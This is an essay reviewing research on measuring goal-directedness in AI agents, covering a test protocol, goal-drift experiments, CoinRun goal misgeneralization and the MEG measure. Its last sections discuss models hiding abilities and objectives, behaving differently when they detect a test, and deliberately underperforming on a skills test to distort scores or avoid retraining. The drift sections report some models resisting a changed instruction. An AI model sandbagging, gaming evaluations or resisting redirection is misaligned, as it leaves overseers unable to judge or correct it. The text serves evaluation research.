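In June 2026, a commenter on LessWrong argued that raw language models are less like optimisers than AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A raw model has learned to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant. It does something radically different when the prompt changes, whereas AlphaGo always tries to win. The person who started the thread replied that such distinctions seem to blur as systems become able to adapt across contexts, and that the difference starts to look like one of degree.

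One could object that the comparison is unfair, because a prompt can set the model's goal, whereas a Go position only gives AlphaGo a starting point. Changing a prompt from "maximise profits" to "minimise emissions" is more like replacing the 2 in the square-root program with a 3. The program then goes to √3, and nobody would call that a failure. On this view, the investigator should hold the prompt fixed.

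An agent's prompt typically contains an instruction and a description of the situation. The investigator should fix the instruction and vary the situation, because fixing both leaves only one starting point, and the only remaining variation comes from the randomness with which the model picks its words.

That doesn't work for raw models, because their prompts need not contain an instruction. A prompt that begins with a recipe or a chess game assigns no task, and the model just continues the text. Saying that its target is always "plausible text" predicts nothing more than saying that it continues text. The commenter's observation therefore holds for raw models until someone names a more informative target that they reach from many prompts.

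The objection also needs evidence that the instruction sets the goal. Without that evidence, someone could excuse any failure by saying that the prompt had given the model a new goal. An investigator can check this by changing the instruction but not the situation, and seeing whether the model goes to the new target.

*PRTS* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robot arms, reports a check of this kind. An earlier model, π0.5, succeeded in 96.9% of a standard set of simulated tasks, but in only 0.8% when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. The paper's own model succeeded in 98.4% and 31.5% respectively. The instruction seems to have had little influence on π0.5, although π0.5 may also have lacked the skill to handle the new objects.

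*Measuring Goal-Directedness* argues that when a system takes instructions, an investigator who asks what outcomes it prefers has to treat the instruction as part of the outcome. A system that raises profits when told to, and lowers emissions when told to, shows a consistent preference for following instructions but no consistent preference between profits and emissions.

### A protocol

The following procedure would make the test usable for a model that acts on instructions:

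1. Fix the instruction, and name the target before the runs begin.
2. Draw starting situations at random from a stated range.
3. Copy some of the runs partway through, disturb one copy and leave the other alone.
4. Work out how well a system that acted at random would do from the same situations.
5. Check separately that the model has the skills the task requires.

Comparing copies matters because some runs would have failed anyway. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a design along these lines. A *harness* is the software that shows an agent its surroundings and carries out its actions. At a set point in a run, the harness shows the agent an out-of-date observation, or none, without changing the surroundings. After a chosen number of further actions, it either shows the agent the current state or asks it to reconsider its plan. The paper compares this run with one that continues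 from the same point without help, to measure how much the help improves or worsens the outcome. To measure the agent's own ability to recover, an investigator would compare an unaided run after a false observation with one in which every observation was correct.

A model's transcript so far can count as part of its starting point. Ordinary starting points have short, clean transcripts, and disturbing a run is a practical way to reach those with long, messy ones. The disturbances are therefore useful, even though Kosoy's argument might seem to make them unnecessary.

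### Separating effort from skill

A model that fails may lack the skill to succeed, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it with the formula

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its skills − random score),

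where each score is an average over many runs. A model that does no better than random choice gets 0. One that does as well as its skills allow gets 1, even if it does the task badly. Lee and McShea's formula for persistence has the same form, but they compare an animal with a perfect path, while Everitt and colleagues compare a model with the best that this particular model could do.

The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To test how well the model could measure, the researchers also had it estimate a single block's height in a separate task. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and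 always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

With three blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 16.25 cm. Suppose a model's measurements are accurate enough for it to build towers averaging 16.1 cm, but the towers it builds average 15.8 cm. Its score is then (15.8 − 15) / (16.1 − 15) ≈ 0.73.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores don't show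 how newer models would perform.

Some of the tasks included disturbances. In one, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaced each action with a random one 20% of the time, so a run of six actions had about a 74% chance of at least one replacement. The environment also added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to some of its updates. No model did this task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored high on goal-directedness because they built as well as they did when the researchers told them which towers to build. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when told which towers to build but no better than the other models at the full task, so it scored lower.

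In another task, a tower of 15 blocks fell when it reached a set height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main measure also rebuilt more.

The formula depends on the model doing its best when the researchers test its skills. If the model in the example had measured as carelessly in the skills test, the simulated builder would also have averaged 15.8 cm, and the model would have scored 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones. They also excluded runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare except among the smaller models, but excluding them could make those models look better, just as counting only the bacteria that arrived did for *E. coli*.

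A low score also doesn't show that a model has no goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and either habit would make it less likely to repeat measurements. Everitt and colleagues compare this with how people and animals always weigh a task against background goals such as saving energy.

### Varying the situation

A system can have a high success rate under standard conditions and still have a very narrow basin. *PRTS* reports robot tests in which a model called π0 succeeded in 94.2% of the standard tasks but only 6.0% when the robot started in a different state. Changing the lighting lowered its success rate much less, to 85.0%. The paper's own model succeeded in 72.4% of the tasks with a changed robot state, although its further training had used only the standard tasks.

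In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the situation more systematically. They gave maps of square grids to the language model GPT-OSS-20B and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes with a single route. The model ran ten times on each of 300 grids and could see the whole map throughout.

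The share of the agent's moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the single-route mazes. In those mazes only one of the four directions is right at each step, so random moves would score 25%. Lee and McShea's correction for chance turns 66.6% into about 0.55.

Arghal and colleagues then rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same, and none of them made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. Its success therefore didn't depend on an accidental feature of the original layouts, such as the goal usually lying in one direction.

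But objects that didn't help the model reach the goal also affected its route. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. An investigator who recorded only whether the model reached the goal would have missed the key's effect. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

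They also trained a *probe*, a small network, to reconstruct from the model's internal activity where the model takes itself and the goal to be. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore sometimes fail because it is mistaken about the map, while still heading for the goal. But one or two of the four directions are usually right on any map, so even random moves would be right between a quarter and half of the time. Altering the internal activity at single layers also didn't reliably change the model's moves, so the researchers haven't shown that the reconstructed map guides its behaviour.

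### Disturbing long runs

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models under pressure during long runs. They told each model to manage a simulated investment fund and either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks fell into two groups, one suited to each goal. The model then received news stories and emails from stakeholders in favour of the other goal, but none contained an order to switch. If a model put 80% of its budget into the stocks suited to its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its *goal drift* was 0.2.

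The drift score compares the model's behaviour under pressure with its own undisturbed behaviour, not with chance. A model that ignored both its instruction and the pressure would score zero, the same as one that held to its goal. A low drift score is therefore evidence of a goal only if the undisturbed runs do better than chance.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. After 30 steps, drift reached between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instruction only stated the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it only stated the emissions goal. Telling the model that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and reminding it to ignore the alternative reduced drift significantly in every case. Results for one wording of an instruction may therefore not hold for another.

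In a harder version, the model was told to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profits. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a drift score above zero for its purchases, although under the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell stocks it already held. The other models also drifted more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them.

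To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which produced little drift in most cases. But when they kept the incoming messages and replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If so, the transcript carries the effect of past steps into later ones, like the stored movement in the square-root program with momentum.

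Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this by having newer models each take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the original goal. When they started afresh, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and other models resisted the same kind of pressure for 30 steps with almost no drift. When they took over the drifted run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

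A model that takes over a bad run is in effect starting from an unusual state, and for most of the models that state lay outside the basin of attraction. The test used a single drifting run from GPT-4o mini, so it shows that such states exist but not how common they are.

Menon and colleagues also improved how drift is scored. They looked at how the model's money was invested at each step, so a model that sold its wrong stocks could return to a score of zero. The earlier measure was based on purchases, so a mistake near the beginning counted until the end, which makes recovery harder to see.

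Some apparent drift was probably misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini didn't follow the goal perfectly until the prompt explicitly told it to use its entire budget, including money tied up in stocks. Investigators should therefore check that a model has understood its instructions before concluding that it has abandoned them.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the instruction from profits to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. This counts as a failure if the target is whatever the current instruction demands, but as strong resistance to redirection if the target is profit.

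*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts agents during tasks on websites by adding to a request, revising it or withdrawing part of it. Across six models, even capable agents often continued on assumptions that the new request had made obsolete. These interruptions change what the agent is asked to do, whereas a false observation or a collapsed tower does not. An investigator should report results for the two kinds of disturbance separately, because an agent that recovered from every collapsed tower might still ignore a change of instructions.

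### The coin or the end of the level

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the goal beforehand. When they don't know what a system is pursuing, its success from many starting points can be consistent with several goals, as Langosco and colleagues showed with a game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, every level had a different layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The trained agent reliably reached the coin, but its goal could equally have been to get the coin or to get to the end of the level.

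The researchers separated the two by putting the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, since a player heading for the end will often run into the coin by accident. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and getting every coin scores 1, the trained agent scores about 0.08.

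"The end of the level" was still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall there or just moving right. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. But the *critic*, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Different parts of the system had learned different targets, so there may be no single answer to what the whole system was pursuing.

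In a simple maze, moving the start can show whether an agent has a goal, and moving the goal can show which goal it has. Suppose an agent has learned to reach a fixed goal from a fixed start. If it has memorised the route, it gets stuck when the start moves. If it is heading for the goal's usual place, it copes with a new start but goes to the wrong square when the goal moves. If it is heading for the goal itself, it copes with both changes. Langosco and colleagues used a statistical test to judge whether a path is easier to explain by a goal or by a fixed rule of behaviour. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent had a goal in each of the last two cases, and about 0.07 for the memorised route.

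CoinRun's varied training levels had not prevented the mistake because the coin was always at the end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

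### Comparing possible goals

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* offers a way to compare candidate goals by how well each predicts a system's choices. For each utility function, it considers agents at every level of competence, from useless to perfect, that are otherwise as random as possible. It finds the one that best predicts the system and measures how much better its predictions are than a uniform guess. The result is the system's *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

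MEG = the largest average, over these agents, of the sum of log(probability given to each choice) − log(1 / number of options).

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because predictable avoidance raises the score as much as predictable pursuit. A system scores 0 for any outcome it can't influence, so people on Earth score 0 for the collision of the two planets, which happens whatever they do.

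The measure can favour a goal other than the one an agent was built to pursue. In one experiment, the researchers calculated the best possible behaviour in a small grid with a cliff along one side, where the goal region could be one to four squares long. They compared the MEG for the true reward with the MEG for the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find:

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility function |
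|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a longer goal region, more ways of behaving do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at that region. But the agent consistently headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better. An observer who didn't know the true reward would have inferred too narrow a goal. (The search for a utility function can also miss the best one, which is presumably why its score is slightly lower in the first row.)

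A system's means are especially hard to tell apart from its ends. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a system can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate outcome, its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. For example, if a robot can affect whether a lamp comes on only by pressing a switch, its MEG for the light can't be higher than its MEG for the switch, even if the light is its goal.

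An investigator can separate the two only by breaking the link between them. Langosco and colleagues did something like this with an agent that had learned to collect keys and open chests. It earned rewards only for opening chests, but in training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

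MEG also depends on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. Measuring a language model against the text it produces would therefore reveal very little. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively at all. I think CoinRun shows that this claim is too strong. An observer can propose the coin as the goal, but then has to explain why the agent runs past it.

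It may still be impossible to narrow the candidate goals down to one. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent acts optimally, sees everything, generalises perfectly and can be tested in any environment the experimenter designs. They doubt that language models meet these conditions.

### What a pass or a failure would show

If a model passes the whole protocol, an investigator can reasonably predict that it will reach the target from other situations in the range tested, even after similar disturbances. If the investigator has also separated the target from the obvious alternatives, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, attributing that goal to the model helps predict what it will do. The result doesn't show whether the model reaches the target by internal search or by rules of thumb.

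A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill, misunderstood the instruction, made little effort or pursued a different goal. The skills check and a clearer instruction can help rule out the first two. To tell the other two apart, evaluators need to specify a rival goal, such as finishing quickly, and test the model in situations where that goal and the instruction would lead to different actions.

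Both results are less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a hidden goal might follow its instructions, or fail a safety test, because doing so served that goal. Arike and colleagues cite experiments in which language models given a strong goal in their prompts hid their abilities and objectives.

The same problem arose in CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so nobody could tell whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin or the end of the level. Similarly, if every run in an evaluation looks like a test, nobody can tell whether the model's goal is to follow the instruction or only to be seen following it. Adding more situations doesn't help if they all look like tests. The investigator has to vary the signs of testing while keeping the task the same, and can vary only the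 signs they know about.

The skills test is vulnerable too. Suppose the tower-building model deliberately measured badly in the skills test, so that the simulated builder averaged only 15.5 cm, and then built real towers averaging 16.1 cm. Its goal-directedness would be 1.1 / 0.5 = 2.2. Everitt and colleagues interpret any score above 1 as a sign that they have misjudged a model's capabilities, so they could notice this trick. But if a model performed equally badly in the skills test and on the real towers, it would score 1, and they would have no such sign.

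Deliberate failure can be evidence of a goal if it follows a pattern. An investigator could give a model many kinds of tasks, each in two versions that differ only in whether the prompt mentions that a high score will lead to retraining. If the model understood both versions but did worse on every kind of task when the prompt mentioned retraining, it would pass a test for the goal of avoiding retraining, even though it failed the test for the goal in its instructions.
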